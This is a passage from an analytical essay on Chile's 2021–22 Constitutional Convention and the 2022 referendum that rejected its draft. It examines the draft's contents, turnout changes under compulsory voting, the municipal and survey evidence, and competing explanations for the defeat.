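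She is right that signatures are a poor measure of what a country wants. But the Convention designed the system and could have done more to explain in advance how little a successful initiative guaranteed. It could also have given the signatories a public answer, or protected existing savings in the draft while leaving the future pension system open. That would have required its supporters to concede much less than adopting the whole initiative.

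### Indigenous consultation and other input

Chile has ratified a treaty that requires it to consult Indigenous peoples on measures that directly affect them. The Convention adopted separate rules for this consultation, which took place in early 2022, while the committees were already writing articles. Only a few thousand people took part. Indigenous groups had more influence through their 17 members of the Convention, who could vote and bargain.

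They could also use initiatives. The committee on justice approved in general a proposal from Doris Aguilera, the president of an Aymara community, to create Indigenous courts. According to the local news site La Región Hoy, each region with Indigenous territory would have had one, with five specialists in Indigenous law and culture. Her proposal added to a broader plan for Indigenous justice that the committee had approved the week before.

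Chileans of African descent had no reserved seat, and their small population made 15,000 signatures hard to collect. So the plenary lowered the threshold for them at the end of December 2021, by 109 votes to 9 with 8 abstentions, as Radio Nuevo Mundo reported in *Rebajan número de firmas a pueblo afrodescendiente para iniciativas populares* (2022).

The Convention's rules listed more than ten forms of participation. Members of the public spoke at hearings, including more than 100 held by the committee that drafted the general rules. Others met in local councils or in groups they organised themselves. Pogrebinschi, who studied Chile's experiments with participation, also mentions citizens' assemblies and an online platform called #TuConstitución. But the Convention never used several of the forms it had created, for lack of time, agreement or technical capacity. One was a referendum during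 the drafting, which would have let voters settle some articles that Convention members could not agree on.

### Scandals and headlines

The worst scandal concerned Rodrigo Rojas Vade, who had become known during the protests as a cancer patient demanding better health care. He won a seat with the List of the People, the largest group of independents, and became one of the Convention's deputy vice-presidents. In September 2021 he admitted that he did not have cancer. The lie was especially damaging because independents had presented themselves as more honest than politicians. He eventually left the Convention, so some accounts, including Euronews (2022), give it 154 members instead of 155.

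Fernández complains that the media and social networks focused almost entirely on embarrassing scenes. Members voted barefoot or sang with a guitar during speeches, and a breast cancer survivor showed her scars in the chamber. One Trotskyist member proposed abolishing the separation of powers, and some environmentalists wanted the constitution to recognise the importance of mushrooms. Opponents began to call the Convention a circus.

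Proposals like these usually failed. In May 2022, for instance, the plenary rejected a committee's plan to nationalise much of the mining industry. Fernández writes that the two-thirds rule kept every extreme position out of the final text, but that the media gave people the opposite impression.

The procedure caused part of this problem. When a committee approved a radical article, newspapers could accurately report the vote, but the plenary might not reject the article until weeks later. People who followed the news casually could easily have heard about the first vote and missed the second. Fernández's claim also depends on what counts as extreme, since many Chileans considered the plurinational state extreme.

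The Convention nevertheless finished on time. It used its one extension and delivered the text on 4 July 2022, exactly a year after it opened. Two thirds of its members had approved each article. Ginsburg and Álvarez think its procedures were badly flawed, but they call this outcome close to miraculous and give much of the credit to members from the Socialist Party. They also argue that the process had moved the conflict of 2019 from the streets into an institution.

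Bartlett (2022) reported in *In Chile, constitutional convention announces full draft of new constitution* that the first full draft, published in May, had 499 articles. Because the Convention worked quickly, the draft contained nearly 100 inconsistencies and errors, and several articles overlapped. The Harmonisation Commission had only a few weeks to fix these problems.

### What the draft contained

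The final text had 57 transitional provisions and 388 articles, more than three times as many articles as Iceland's draft. GIGA finds that parts read more like a political manifesto than a constitution, and suspects that some members just wanted their own interests mentioned.

Article 1 described Chile as "plurinational, intercultural, regional and ecological". The draft named 11 Indigenous peoples and gave them a right to self-determination, including self-government, within a single and indivisible country. They would have had reserved seats in elected bodies and rights to their traditional lands. Their justice systems would have worked alongside the national courts but would have had to respect constitutional rights, and the Supreme Court could have heard challenges to their decisions.

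The draft would have required the state to guarantee health care, education, housing and social security. It also included less common rights to water, food and a minimum supply of energy. As Landau and Dixon (2023) note in *Utopian constitutionalism in Chile*, the draft emphasised public provision of these services, whereas Chile relies heavily on private providers. Other provisions covered a right to sport, rights for neurodivergent people and the right of small farmers to use traditional seeds. The draft guaranteed access to abortion and left the conditions, including any time limit, to ordinary law.

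A Chamber of Regions with fewer powers would have replaced the Senate after four years. Women would have held at least half the places on all collective state bodies and on the boards of state companies, with no upper limit. The state would have been required to combat climate change and to teach people about the environment. A new ombudsman would have defended the rights of nature, and a new agency would have managed water. Gloria Alvarado, a Convention member quoted by Dialogue Earth, called the text "socio-ecological" because people are part of nature.

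Some of these provisions had precedents. Ecuador had recognised the rights of nature in 2008, and both Ecuador and Bolivia already called themselves plurinational. But according to Landau and Dixon, Chile's constitution would have been the first in the world to require gender parity across all state institutions, and its environmental provisions were arguably the most ambitious anywhere.

Landau and Dixon doubt that much of the draft would have worked. It left most of the details to Congress, which was far more conservative than the Convention and would have stayed in place for years. The transitional provisions set some deadlines for new laws but usually set no penalty for missing them. Congress would also have had to create the new ombudsmen and agencies before they could enforce anything. Landau and Dixon contrast this with Colombia's 1991 constitution, which temporarily let the president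 make laws by decree to put it into effect.

Their criticism is persuasive on social rights, because a right to housing means little until a legislature pays for houses. But leaving so much to Congress also had a democratic justification, since later voters could have decided how fast to go and how much to spend. Leaving these decisions to Congress also makes the draft less drastic than its list of rights suggests. The articles on the plurinational state and the Senate, however, would have changed the country's institutions and not only its ambitions.

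## Who voted on Chile's 2022 draft, and where did it lose?

Chileans rejected the Convention's draft on 4 September 2022 by 61.9% to 38.1%, on a turnout of 85.8%, according to International IDEA's *Chileans reject new constitution* (2022). The draft lost in all 16 regions. Polls had predicted a defeat, but not such a large one. The 7.9 million people who voted against the draft made up 52% of all registered voters and outnumbered everyone who voted in the 2020 referendum that began the process.

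Voting was compulsory, as the parties had agreed in 2019. According to InDepthNews, until 2012 Chileans chose whether to register, and anyone who registered had to vote. A reform then made registration automatic and voting voluntary. Turnout fell to about 35% in the 2016 municipal elections, according to Faro UDD's *Votantes, territorios y reordenamiento electoral* (2025). The 2022 referendum was the first vote to combine automatic registration with compulsory voting, and people who did not vote risked a fine.

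### Newcomers and switchers

Support for a new constitution was 78% in 2020, and support for the actual draft was 38% in 2022, so it looks as if half the supporters changed their minds. But Unholster's *Plebiscito 2022* warns that comparing percentages can mislead, because so many more people voted the second time. The numbers of votes, mostly from Libertad y Desarrollo's *Plebiscito de salida 2022* (2022), give a different picture:

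| Vote | Votes cast | Turnout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referendum, October 2020 | 7.57 million | 51% | 5.90 million for a new constitution, 1.63 million against |
| Convention election, May 2021 | 6.5 million | 43% | The right won 37 of 155 seats |
| Presidential runoff, December 2021 | 8.36 million | 56% | 4.62 million for Gabriel Boric (left), 3.65 million for José Antonio Kast (right) |
| Referendum, September 2022 | 13.02 million | 86% | 4.86 million for the draft, 7.89 million against |

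Between the two referendums, the "approve" side lost 1.04 million votes and the "reject" side gained 6.25 million. Valid votes rose by only 5.21 million, so new voters alone cannot account for the change.

The number of 2020 supporters who switched depends on how the newcomers voted. If everyone who cast a valid vote in 2020 did so again in 2022, there were 5.21 million newcomers. If a share *n* of them voted for the draft, the net number of 2020 supporters who voted against it is 1.04 million + (5.21 million × *n*).

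| Newcomers who voted for the draft | 2020 supporters who switched | Share of 2020 supporters | Draft's support among 2020 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.04 million | 18% | 65% |
| 5% | 1.30 million | 22% | 61% |
| 21% | 2.13 million | 36% | 50% |
| 31% | 2.66 million | 45% | 43% |
| 38% | 3.02 million | 51% | 38% |
| 50% | 3.65 million | 62% | 30% |

The third row is the most important. If more than 21% of newcomers voted for the draft, it also lost among the people who had voted in 2020. If fewer did, it won among those earlier voters and was defeated by the newcomers' votes.

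Libertad y Desarrollo, a right-leaning think tank, estimates that 5% of the newcomers supported the draft. It compared the referendum with the presidential runoff, in which 4.5 million fewer people cast valid votes. The draft won 239,035 more votes than Boric had won in the runoff, and "reject" won 4,235,812 more than Kast had, or 95% of the increase.

This assumes that all of Boric's voters supported the draft and all of Kast's opposed it. If one in ten of Boric's voters rejected it, the share of newcomers who voted against it falls from 95% to 84%. If one in five did, it falls to 74%. Such defections are likely, because the think tank's own analysis names prominent centre-left politicians who campaigned against the draft. Boric's runoff voters were also not all on the left. *The evolving categories multinomial distribution* (2025), which presents a statistical method for estimating how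 votes move between elections, found that people who had backed the eliminated candidate Franco Parisi preferred Boric to Kast by nearly two to one, though many abstained.

Opinion polls suggest that the draft was also losing among regular voters. Panel Ciudadano UDD's *Los 5 millones de votantes* (2023) separates the 7 to 8 million people who usually vote from the 5 to 5.5 million who voted only when it became compulsory. It found large differences between the two groups and argues that polls underestimated "reject" because ordinary surveys fail to reach the compulsory voters. If that is right, the polls mostly measured regular voters, and they still showed "reject" ahead.

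*The Impact of Socio-Political Cleavages on Constitutional Referendums* (Morales and Pérez-Cosgaya, 2025) reports one such survey, of 2,117 people questioned online in the ten days before the vote. Among those who chose a side, 57% intended to reject the draft. If people who had voted in 2020 split the same way, about 31% of newcomers supported the draft, and 45% of those who had backed a new constitution in 2020 had switched to rejecting the draft. These estimates are rough because the survey did not single out people who had voted in 2020.

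Cella and Rau, writing in Good Authority, also think the draft would probably have failed under voluntary voting, though by less. They argue that undecided people often stay home when voting is voluntary and tend to choose the status quo when it is compulsory. They add that the 2020 electorate was unusual. The right was divided over whether to begin the process, and reported turnout was 17 percentage points higher among left-leaning Chileans than among right-leaning ones. By 2022 the right was united against the draft, so even a voluntary vote would probably have drawn a more conservative electorate.

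These sums show only net changes, not how any individual voted, so people may have switched in both directions. Some 2020 voters had died or stayed at home by 2022, so there were more than 5.21 million newcomers. People who switched had not necessarily changed their minds, since someone could want a new constitution in 2020 and dislike this one. The only firm figure is that at least 1.04 million people who had voted for a new constitution did not vote for this draft.

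Voting was voluntary for Chileans abroad, according to Primicias' *Chile rechaza con un aplastante 62% la propuesta de nueva Constitución* (2022), and LAB's *Chile* reports that they approved the draft. But only 59,150 of them voted, according to the Ministerio de Relaciones Exteriores (2022), and emigrants differ from other Chileans in too many ways for their vote to show how Chile would have voted if voting had been voluntary there too.

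### Where the draft lost

Fernández and Guzmán (2022), in *Resultados Plebiscito 2022*, compared Chile's municipalities using a nearly complete count. They sorted them into fifths by characteristics such as income and averaged the vote against the draft in each fifth:

| Municipalities sorted by | Lowest fifth | Middle fifth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 75.1% | 65.2% | 60.5% |
| How rural they are | 57.7% | 69.5% | 72.5% |
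| Share of evangelicals | 64.5% | 66.0% | 73.9% |
| Share of Indigenous residents | 72.4% | 60.8% | 72.3% |

Most of these averages are above the national result of 61.9%, apparently because a village counts as much as a large city in them. The draft did worst in poor, rural and evangelical places. It lost about as heavily where many Indigenous people live as where very few do, although it offered Indigenous peoples more than any earlier Chilean constitution.

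Five of the eight municipalities that approved the draft were in the Santiago region. The others were the port of San Antonio and the islands of Rapa Nui (Easter Island) and Juan Fernández. The draft would have given both islands special territory status. At the other extreme, it won 5% of the vote in Colchane, a mostly Aymara municipality on the Bolivian border. Its mayor said the process had ignored problems such as migration. In Vitacura, one of Santiago's richest districts, 86% voted against the draft.

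How municipalities voted in the 1988 referendum on extending Pinochet's rule explains only part of where the draft lost. In the fifth of municipalities where Pinochet had done best, 74% rejected the draft, as did 59% in the fifth where he had done worst.

Fernández and Guzmán found that richer municipalities were more likely to reject the draft than poorer ones with similar levels of education, rurality and other characteristics. Simple averages by income don't separate the effects of income, rurality and schooling, because poor municipalities are often rural and have less schooling.

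Morales and Pérez-Cosgaya used municipal results and their survey to study whether the old divisions in Chilean politics, over religion, class, the countryside and the dictatorship, still mattered in 2022. For the municipalities, they estimated how the vote varied with the shares of religious, poor and rural residents, and let the effect of poverty differ between the Santiago region and the rest of the country. For the survey, they estimated how each person's voting intention varied with religion, income and attitude to democracy, alongside age, gender, ideology and approval of the president.

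Each additional percentage point of evangelicals in a municipality was associated with about 0.3 points more opposition to the draft. In the survey, 59% of evangelicals intended to reject it and 13% to approve it, while among people with no religion, 38% intended to approve it and 30% to reject it. People who thought an authoritarian government could sometimes be preferable opposed the draft by 62% to 11%, while those who always preferred democracy supported it by 41% to 36%. Approval of the president predicted votes better than any of the old divisions.

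The results on class are inconsistent. Each additional point of poverty was associated with about half a point more opposition outside Santiago, but about 1.5 points less in the Santiago region. Morales and Pérez-Cosgaya also say the draft narrowly won in that region's poorest municipalities, but this is overstated. Ñuñoa, one of the five municipalities there that approved it, is upper-middle-class, and La Pintana, one of the poorest, voted 62% against.

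Among survey respondents who chose a side, opposition to the draft varied little by income. It ranged from 56% to 59% across income groups, excluding the richest, which had fewer than 30 people. However, 43% of the poorest respondents chose neither side, compared with 11% of the richest. Morales and Pérez-Cosgaya presume that many of the poorest who chose neither side eventually voted to reject. That would fit the size of the defeat, but the survey cannot confirm it.

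### What municipal results can hide

Inferring how individuals voted from an area's totals is called the ecological fallacy. If 30% of a municipality's voters are Indigenous and 70% of all its votes went against the draft, every Indigenous voter could have supported it while everyone else opposed it, or most voters in both groups could have opposed it.

In Morales and Pérez-Cosgaya's data, municipalities with more Catholics were less opposed to the draft, but Catholics in the survey opposed it by 49% to 26%, a wider margin than the sample as a whole. This is probably because places with fewer Catholics tend to have more evangelicals, who opposed the draft even more strongly. The two researchers acknowledge that municipal patterns may not reflect individuals' views, and they check them against the survey where they can. The survey covered only towns and cities, so their rural finding applies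 to rural places, not necessarily to individual rural voters.

The totals are also misleading for Indigenous voters. In *Indigenous Voices and Votes*, Disi Pavlic found that municipalities with more Indigenous residents were more opposed to the draft. But after he accounted for poverty, schooling, rurality, population, earlier protests and the 2021 vote for Kast, larger Mapuche and Rapa Nui populations were associated with less opposition, and larger Diaguita and Kawésqar populations with more. Most other groups showed no clear pattern. Violent protests over Indigenous claims were also associated with more opposition before he accounted for the other factors, but with less afterward.

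Even these better estimates describe places rather than individual voters. Disi Pavlic suggests that the draft appealed more to rural Indigenous voters than to urban ones, because the pattern was more favourable in rural municipalities. But non-Indigenous voters living there could also have produced that difference.

Others drew much bolder conclusions. Hugo Alcamán, a Mapuche leader who campaigned against the draft, said that "the Mapuche people is against violence, as it demonstrated in the plebiscite". The municipal results cannot show what the Mapuche thought. Libertad y Desarrollo makes the same error when it cites correlations between municipalities to support its claim about 19 out of 20 new votes.

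Kast won the 2025 presidential runoff with 58%. The 2022 vote against the draft statistically accounts for 94% of the variation in his vote between municipalities, according to Fernández and Guzmán's *Presidenciales 2025* (2025). Panel Ciudadano UDD's *Chile Sumergido Emerge* (2025) argues from the similar maps that the country did not turn ideologically, and that new voters explain both results better than an abrupt change among regular voters. But similar maps do not show that the same people voted the same way, or that regular voters had kept their opinions. Morales and Pérez-Cosgaya's finding that opposition was higher where turnout had grown most (a correlation of 0.64) has the same limitation, since regular voters in those places may also have disliked the draft. Panel Ciudadano UDD's earlier surveys of individuals are better evidence that compelled voters were different.

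### Two electorates

About 6.5 million people voted in the Convention election and 13 million in the referendum. At least half of the referendum voters had therefore not voted in the election for the Convention that wrote the draft.

The second electorate also had a different class make-up. Contreras Aguirre and Morales (2024), in *Masking turnout inequality*, found that compulsory voting reduced the class gap in turnout but also produced more invalid ballots. Nodo XXI's *Ganar sin perder* (2024) describes the return of working-class Chileans, who had been the least likely to vote, as decisive for both constitutional referendums. The survey figures on class and the result in Vitacura give little reason to blame poor voters for the defeat, as some supporters of the draft did.

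The Convention's support seems to have grown very little after its election. Lists other than the right's won about 4.5 million votes in May 2021, and some 280,000 people used the separate Indigenous ballots. Sixteen months later, 4.9 million people voted for the draft. The two groups of voters may not have been the same people, but a coalition with three quarters of the Convention's seats had the votes of only about a third of registered voters.

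In 2012, 31% of Iceland's registered voters approved their draft, almost the same as the 32% in Chile. Iceland's draft still won clearly because most of the other registered voters stayed at home. The share of votes each draft won depended heavily on who had to vote, so it is hard to say that Icelanders wanted their constitution and Chileans did not.

Because turnout was low in May 2021, the Convention's two-thirds majorities were a poor guide to what the country would accept. The election was still valid, since everyone had the chance to take part. When Chileans elected new drafters in 2023, voting was compulsory, as it had been in the 2022 referendum.

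## Why did Chileans reject the 2022 draft?

Voters approve new constitutions in about 96% of referendums on them, according to an estimate cited by Gonzalez-Ocantos and Melendez. Alemán and Navia (2023) argue in *Chile's Failed Constitution* that Chile was an exception because the text was radical and out of step with most Chileans, the Convention's inexperienced members made too many mistakes, and President Gabriel Boric, the best-known supporter of reform, had become unpopular.

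In *Chile's Constitutional Chaos*, Piscopo and Siavelis (2023) call the draft a blueprint for social democracy and dispute that it was radical. They argue that its right-wing opponents misrepresented it, partly through false claims, and that the Convention's disorderly proceedings had made voters easier to mislead.

These explanations are compatible, but it is harder to say how much each contributed, because a single vote to reject the draft could reflect both dislike of the president and distrust of the Convention.

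### Was the draft too far to the left?

The argument about content usually refers to the median voter, the person in the middle when voters are ordered from left to right. If everyone votes for the option closer to their own position, the option closer to the median voter wins.

Suppose the line runs from 0 on the left to 10 on the right, with the median voter at 5 and the existing constitution at 8. Any draft between 2 and 8 would win, because it would be closer to the median voter than the existing constitution is. A draft at 1 would lose, even though a majority would have accepted many other replacements.

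In *How not to write a constitution*, Larrain, Negretto and Voigt (2023) argue that most Convention members had little reason to moderate their proposals because they never saw keeping the 1980 constitution as a realistic outcome. After 78% voted for a new constitution in 2020, a wide range of drafts looked able to win, and the right had too few seats in the Convention to demand concessions.

The timing of the polls roughly fits this explanation. Average support for the future constitution was 56% in January 2022, before the public knew what the committees had approved. It fell from 47% in February to 35% in May, while the plenary was voting on the committees' reports. But Boric took office in March and soon lost popularity, so the timing alone cannot separate the two causes.

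Public support also differed widely between the draft's proposals, which a single left-right scale doesn't show. Universidad Alberto Hurtado's *Una radiografía de la sociedad chilena* (2022) reports an online survey of 1,012 people about three weeks after the referendum. Respondents favoured replacing private ownership of water rights with permits, much as the draft had proposed, by 57% to 14%. They opposed letting Indigenous peoples have their own justice system, even one subordinate to Chilean law, by 58% to 18%. Asked how the state should recognise Indigenous peoples, 48% leaned towards a single nation with several cultures and 22% towards a plurinational state.

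Jacobin's *Chile’s Vote Was a Rebuke of the 21st-Century Left. Will We Listen?* (2022) argues that the draft failed because it focused on identity, not because it was too far left. The survey supports this on Indigenous questions but less so on gender. Among people who voted against the draft, 40% named plurinationality as one of the topics that most influenced them, 13% named abortion, and 4% named gender parity in public office.

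### What voters said afterwards

The Centro de Estudios Públicos (CEP), a Chilean research centre, interviewed 1,441 people face to face in November and December 2022. Those who had voted against the draft chose their two most important reasons from a list. The results come from Centro de Estudios Públicos' *Cuestionario Encuesta CEP N° 88* (2023):

| Reason for rejecting the draft | Chose it first or second |
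|---|---|
| How the Convention's members worked | 32.6% |
| It would divide Chileans | 26.1% |
| It would harm the economy | 20.1% |
| The organisation of the state | 16.3% |
| Chile does not need a new constitution | 15.1% |
| Plurinationality | 13.9% |
| Social rights | 13.1% |
| Dislike of politics | 12.3% |
| Public security | 12.2% |
| Boric's government | 11.3% |
| Women's rights | 5.3% |
| The ecological approach | 1.1% |

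The most popular answer is ambiguous. People who objected to how the convention's members worked could have meant their behaviour in the chamber, their treatment of the political right or the quality of their drafting. Those who feared division could also have meant either the bitter debate or the plurinational state.

Before showing the list, CEP asked people to explain their vote in their own words. In *Apruebo y rechazo en septiembre 2022*, Mascareño, Rozas and colleagues (2023) counted which words appeared together in 575 of these answers from people who had voted against the draft. The most common pair was "no gustó" ("didn't like"), which appeared 72 times, and they conclude that people objected mainly to the text. The counts give this conclusion limited support, because the fuller phrase "didn't like the proposal" appeared only five times. Some people used other words to say they disliked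 the proposal, but others meant that they disliked the Convention's members, whom some called clowns.

Reasons people give after a vote are weak evidence of what caused it. By November, respondents knew the result and had heard commentators explain it. People also don't always know why they voted as they did, and they may prefer to give a reason that sounds considered. Only 11.3% of those who voted against the draft named Boric's government as a reason. Yet among respondents who said how they had voted, 80% of those who disapproved of the government had rejected the draft, compared with 13% of those who approved of it.

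Before the vote, people gave different reasons. In a Signos poll reported by El Maule Informa, the leading reasons for rejecting the draft were the separate justice system for Indigenous peoples (23.5%) and the changes to the two chambers of Congress (22%). Voters may have forgotten such details by November. Piscopo suggests something similar in Democracy Paradox's *Jennifer Piscopo on the Constitutional Chaos in Chile* (2023), saying that voters remember "the circus of the convention over the substance of what it did". The answers may also differ because the pollsters offered different options, and CEP's list did not include Indigenous justice.

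Many people who voted against the draft did not admit it to CEP's interviewers. Of those who said they had voted, 46.9% reported rejecting the draft, about 14 points below the actual share of all ballots cast against it. Another 14% would not or could not say how they had voted. Most of them had probably rejected the draft, and CEP did not ask them why.

### Trust in the Convention

Trust in the Convention fell from 51% in January 2022 to 43% in May, according to Larrain and colleagues. A Cadem poll early in Boric's presidency, reported by El Maule Informa, found that trust had fallen seven points to 44%, while 55% distrusted the Convention. The share who thought its members were reaching the agreements they needed fell ten points to 42%, and Boric's approval fell five points to 45%.

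*¿Por qué ganó el rechazo a la nueva Constitución chilena?* (Titelman, 2022) begins its explanation of the defeat with the public's rejection of the Convention's politics of spectacle. Larrain and colleagues trace the spectacle partly to the Convention's rules. Members could not run for elected office for a year afterwards, so they had less need to keep colleagues' goodwill for later deals. Live broadcasts rewarded members for attracting attention and made it harder for them to change position without losing face.

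Distrust was probably not the whole explanation, however, because support for the future constitution fell by 21 points between January and May, while trust in the Convention fell by 8. By May, more people trusted the Convention than intended to approve its text. The two questions differ, though, and some of those who trusted the Convention may have been undecided about how to vote.

Voters may have relied more on trust because the draft had 388 articles. In the Universidad Alberto Hurtado survey, 38% of those who voted against the draft said they had read it and were well informed, compared with 51% of its supporters. Both figures are probably too high, since people tend to overstate how much they have read. Anyone who had not read the draft had to rely on other people's descriptions and on their opinion of the people who wrote it.

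### An experiment with imaginary constitutions

Gonzalez-Ocantos and Melendez tried to measure the effect of the draft's contents without asking people for their reasons. Their national face-to-face survey, conducted during the campaign, included a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random.

Each respondent saw four pairs of imaginary constitutions, chose one from each pair and rated both. The 81 possible constitutions varied in four features, each with three versions: one close to the 1980 constitution, one close to the 2022 draft, and one that the Convention had debated and discarded.

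Because chance decided which version appeared, the other features average out. If people choose constitutions with a public pension guarantee more often than those with only individual savings, the researchers can attribute the difference to pensions. The table compares the versions closest to the two real texts:

| Feature | Like the 1980 constitution | Like the 2022 draft | Effect of the draft's version |
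|---|---|---|---|
| Nature of the state | Unitary | Plurinational and intercultural | No significant difference |
| Congress | Chamber of Deputies and Senate | Chambers of Deputies and Regions | No significant difference |
| Pensions | Individual savings | Public guarantee | More popular |
| Nature and property | No state role in protecting nature | Nature comes before property rights | More popular |

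Only the pension result was statistically significant both when people chose between constitutions and when they rated them. People who planned to approve the draft liked most of its features. Those who planned to reject it were largely indifferent, except that they favoured a unitary state. Indigenous respondents favoured a plurinational state but were indifferent to the version in the draft, which was both plurinational and intercultural.

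The survey also asked how warmly people felt towards the 1980 constitution and the new draft. Many who intended to reject the draft felt much the same about both. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Melendez conclude that the draft inspired people on the left but few others, and that its clauses were less divisive than other scholars had assumed.

The researchers acknowledge that their experiment tested only four features. It left out Indigenous justice, the leading objection in the Signos poll, as well as abortion and health care. An average close to zero can also hide disagreement, because people who like a feature cancel out those who dislike it. A minority with strong views can move the average too, and the researchers suspect this explains why the public pension guarantee did well.

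Feelings were stronger in the Universidad Alberto Hurtado survey, where 70% of people who had voted against the draft leaned towards the statement that rejecting it had saved Chile from a disaster. They may have been thinking of clauses that were not included in the experiment, or of the government that supported the text.

Still, a conjoint experiment can identify a damaging clause. *Gambling on the Constitution* (2024) used the method on Chile's second draft and found that a clause protecting unborn life was pivotal. The 2022 experiment found nothing comparable, which is reasonable evidence that the four features it tested did not by themselves cause the first draft's rejection.

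### A vote against the president?

If most opponents did not object strongly to those features, they may have been voting on something else, which political scientists call second-order voting. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Melendez modelled which attitudes predicted an intention to approve the draft. Support for the government had the largest effect, with a one-unit increase raising the probability of approval by 56 percentage points. Identifying with a party that campaigned for the draft raised it by 43 points, and a shift of one standard deviation to the political left raised it by 5. People's views of the economy made no significant difference.

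The 56-point and 5-point effects are not directly comparable, because the first is for a change of one unit in support for the government and the second is for a change of one standard deviation in ideology. If support for the government was a yes-or-no variable, one unit is the full difference between an opponent and a supporter. If 37% of respondents were supporters, one standard deviation would be about 0.48 units, and a change of that size would have an effect of roughly 27 points. That would be about five times the effect of ideology, rather than eleven.

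The researchers also put ideology and attitudes to the government in separate models. Left-wing voters were more likely to support both Boric and the draft, so the 56 points probably include some of the effect of ideology. But Morales and Pérez-Cosgaya found the same link in a survey after accounting for ideology.

Boric's government had publicly linked its programme to the result. Giorgio Jackson, one of his ministers, said in June that the government could not achieve its main goals under the 1980 constitution. Camila Vallejo, another minister, said in August that its programme depended mostly on the referendum. Voters who opposed the programme therefore had a good reason to reject the draft, which makes it hard to distinguish votes against the government from votes against the text.

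Boric's approval fell from 50% in March to 37% at the time of the referendum, and its correlation with support for the draft was 0.90. Any two figures that fall over the same six months are likely to be strongly correlated, so this is weaker evidence of a link than it appears. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Melendez accept that the influence could have run both ways, with the Convention's problems also damaging the president. They also cite causes of his decline that had little to do with the draft, including a worsening economy and violence by armed Indigenous groups.

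### Disinformation and negative messages

Opponents of the draft spread several false claims about it. Fernández, the Convention member, recalls the slogan "You would lose your homes". A commentator quoted by Courthouse News also mentions false claims that private health care would end and that abortion would be legal up to nine months. She argues that supporters spent so much of the campaign denying such stories that they could not make their own case.

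The draft's wording sometimes made false claims about it harder to refute. For example, it left any time limit on abortion to ordinary law, so supporters answering the claim that it legalised abortion up to nine months could not point to a limit in the text.

*Information Disorder in the Chilean Constitutional Process* (Charney, Mayer and Santander, 2025) examines disinformation from leading political authorities instead of concentrating on social networks and their algorithms. This is a useful correction, because false claims can also reach voters through television and newspapers. Only 9% of those who voted against the draft named social networks as their most important source of information, while 23% named television discussion programmes.

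It is much harder to show that false claims changed the result. The draft lost by 3.03 million votes, so false claims would have had to switch about 1.52 million people from approval to rejection, nearly one in five of those who voted against it.

People's answers to surveys about disinformation mostly reflected which side they were on. In the Universidad Alberto Hurtado survey, 71% of the draft's supporters thought the campaign had been dirty and full of lies, compared with 36% of its opponents. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Melendez found that people who reported seeing fake news were more likely to approve the draft. Complaining about fake news had become part of the campaign for approval, so supporters were more likely to report seeing it. The two researchers do not think fake news helped the draft.

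The final campaign also cannot explain all of the draft's loss of support, because support had already dropped to 35% in May, two months before the Convention delivered the final text. Accurate reports of unpopular proposals contributed to this earlier fall, and false claims may have too, since the dispute over pension savings began in March.

An August 2022 experiment, which Cella and Rau describe in Good Authority, gives better evidence that negative messages worked. An online panel of 1,204 people, designed to be nationally representative, read different descriptions of the constitution. Calling it extreme and divisive increased opposition, but calling it reasonable and based on consensus did not increase support.

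The experiment tested characterisations of the draft, not false statements about it. Cella and Rau do not give the size of the effect. One explanation is that people generally pay more attention to possible losses than to possible gains. Another is that after a year of news about the Convention's quarrels, few undecided people believed it had worked by consensus. Either would have made the draft hard to defend, even against honest criticism.

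Some observers sympathetic to the draft did not see disinformation as the main cause. Project Syndicate's *Chile Says No to Revolution* accepts that disinformation played a part but argues that the far-reaching reforms alienated people who supported the rights in the text. According to CIVICUS's *Chile’s constitutional process*, Boric's government avoided blaming disinformation and acknowledged that the proposed changes did not match most people's priorities.

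### Popular clauses, unpopular package

Gonzalez-Ocantos and Melendez quote Alemán and Navia's argument that several groups, none necessarily a majority, disliked different parts of the draft and together defeated it. This means a constitution can fail even if every clause in it is popular. Suppose there are three disputed clauses and four equal groups of voters. Three of the groups each refuse any constitution that contains one particular clause, and the fourth accepts everything:

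| Voters | Clause A | Clause B | Clause C | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 25% | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second 25% | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third 25% | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Fourth 25% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total in favour | 75% | 75% | 75% | 25% |

A body that votes on one article at a time, as the Convention did, could approve all three clauses without noticing the problem.

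Voters face a similar difficulty when they elect drafters. I-CONnect gives the hypothetical example of a farmer who votes for a candidate because of climate change. The candidate then proposes replacing the farmer's water rights with permits.

The evidence from 2022 fits the example only in part. Objections were certainly scattered. When the Universidad Alberto Hurtado survey let people name up to three topics that had influenced their vote, no topic was chosen by a majority of those who had rejected the draft:

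| Topic | Voted against the draft | Voted for it |
|---|---|---|
| Plurinationality | 40% | 7% |
| Health | 34% | 47% |
| Security | 32% | 8% |
| Property rights | 30% | 5% |
| Pension funds | 28% | 29% |
| Housing | 23% | 15% |
| Replacing the Senate | 21% | 10% |
| Education | 18% | 44% |

But the people who rejected the draft named almost three topics each on average, so removing a single clause might not have won many of them over. Some parts of the draft were also unpopular by themselves. In the Cadem poll, 72% considered Chilean society multicultural rather than plurinational, and the later survey found a clear majority against separate Indigenous justice.

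The conjoint experiment offers another test. Suppose a third of the draft's opponents could not accept a feature and the rest did not care about it. In two thirds of the pairs that included a constitution with the feature, the rival would lack it. Only the indifferent opponents would choose the constitution with the feature, and they would do so half the time, so it would win 33% of opponents' choices. In the remaining pairs, both constitutions would have the feature, so opponents would choose each 50% of the time. Overall, opponents would choose constitutions with the feature about 39% of the time.

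Gonzalez-Ocantos and Melendez found no statistically significant penalty among opponents for any of the draft's four features, although the plurinational and intercultural state came closest to one. The example therefore does not fit the features they tested, but it could fit clauses they left out. A weaker version of the argument is more plausible, namely that some unpopular clauses lost the draft votes, others added smaller doubts, and few opponents found enough to like in the text to outweigh them.

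### The promise of a second attempt

Most of the parties campaigning against the draft promised not to block another attempt at a new constitution. The referendum legally offered a choice between the draft and the 1980 constitution, but Larrain and colleagues argue that voters saw a third option, a better draft later. Social Europe's *The explicable non-death of neoliberalism in Chile* also lists the hope of a "do-over" among the common explanations for the result.

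The promise of another draft made rejection less risky for people who preferred the 2022 draft to the existing constitution but did not like it much. Suppose such a voter values the 1980 constitution at 0, the 2022 draft at 4 and a better future draft at 10. If rejection is final, the voter should approve. If rejection gives a 50% chance of the better draft and otherwise leaves the 1980 constitution in place, it is worth 5 on average, so the voter should reject.

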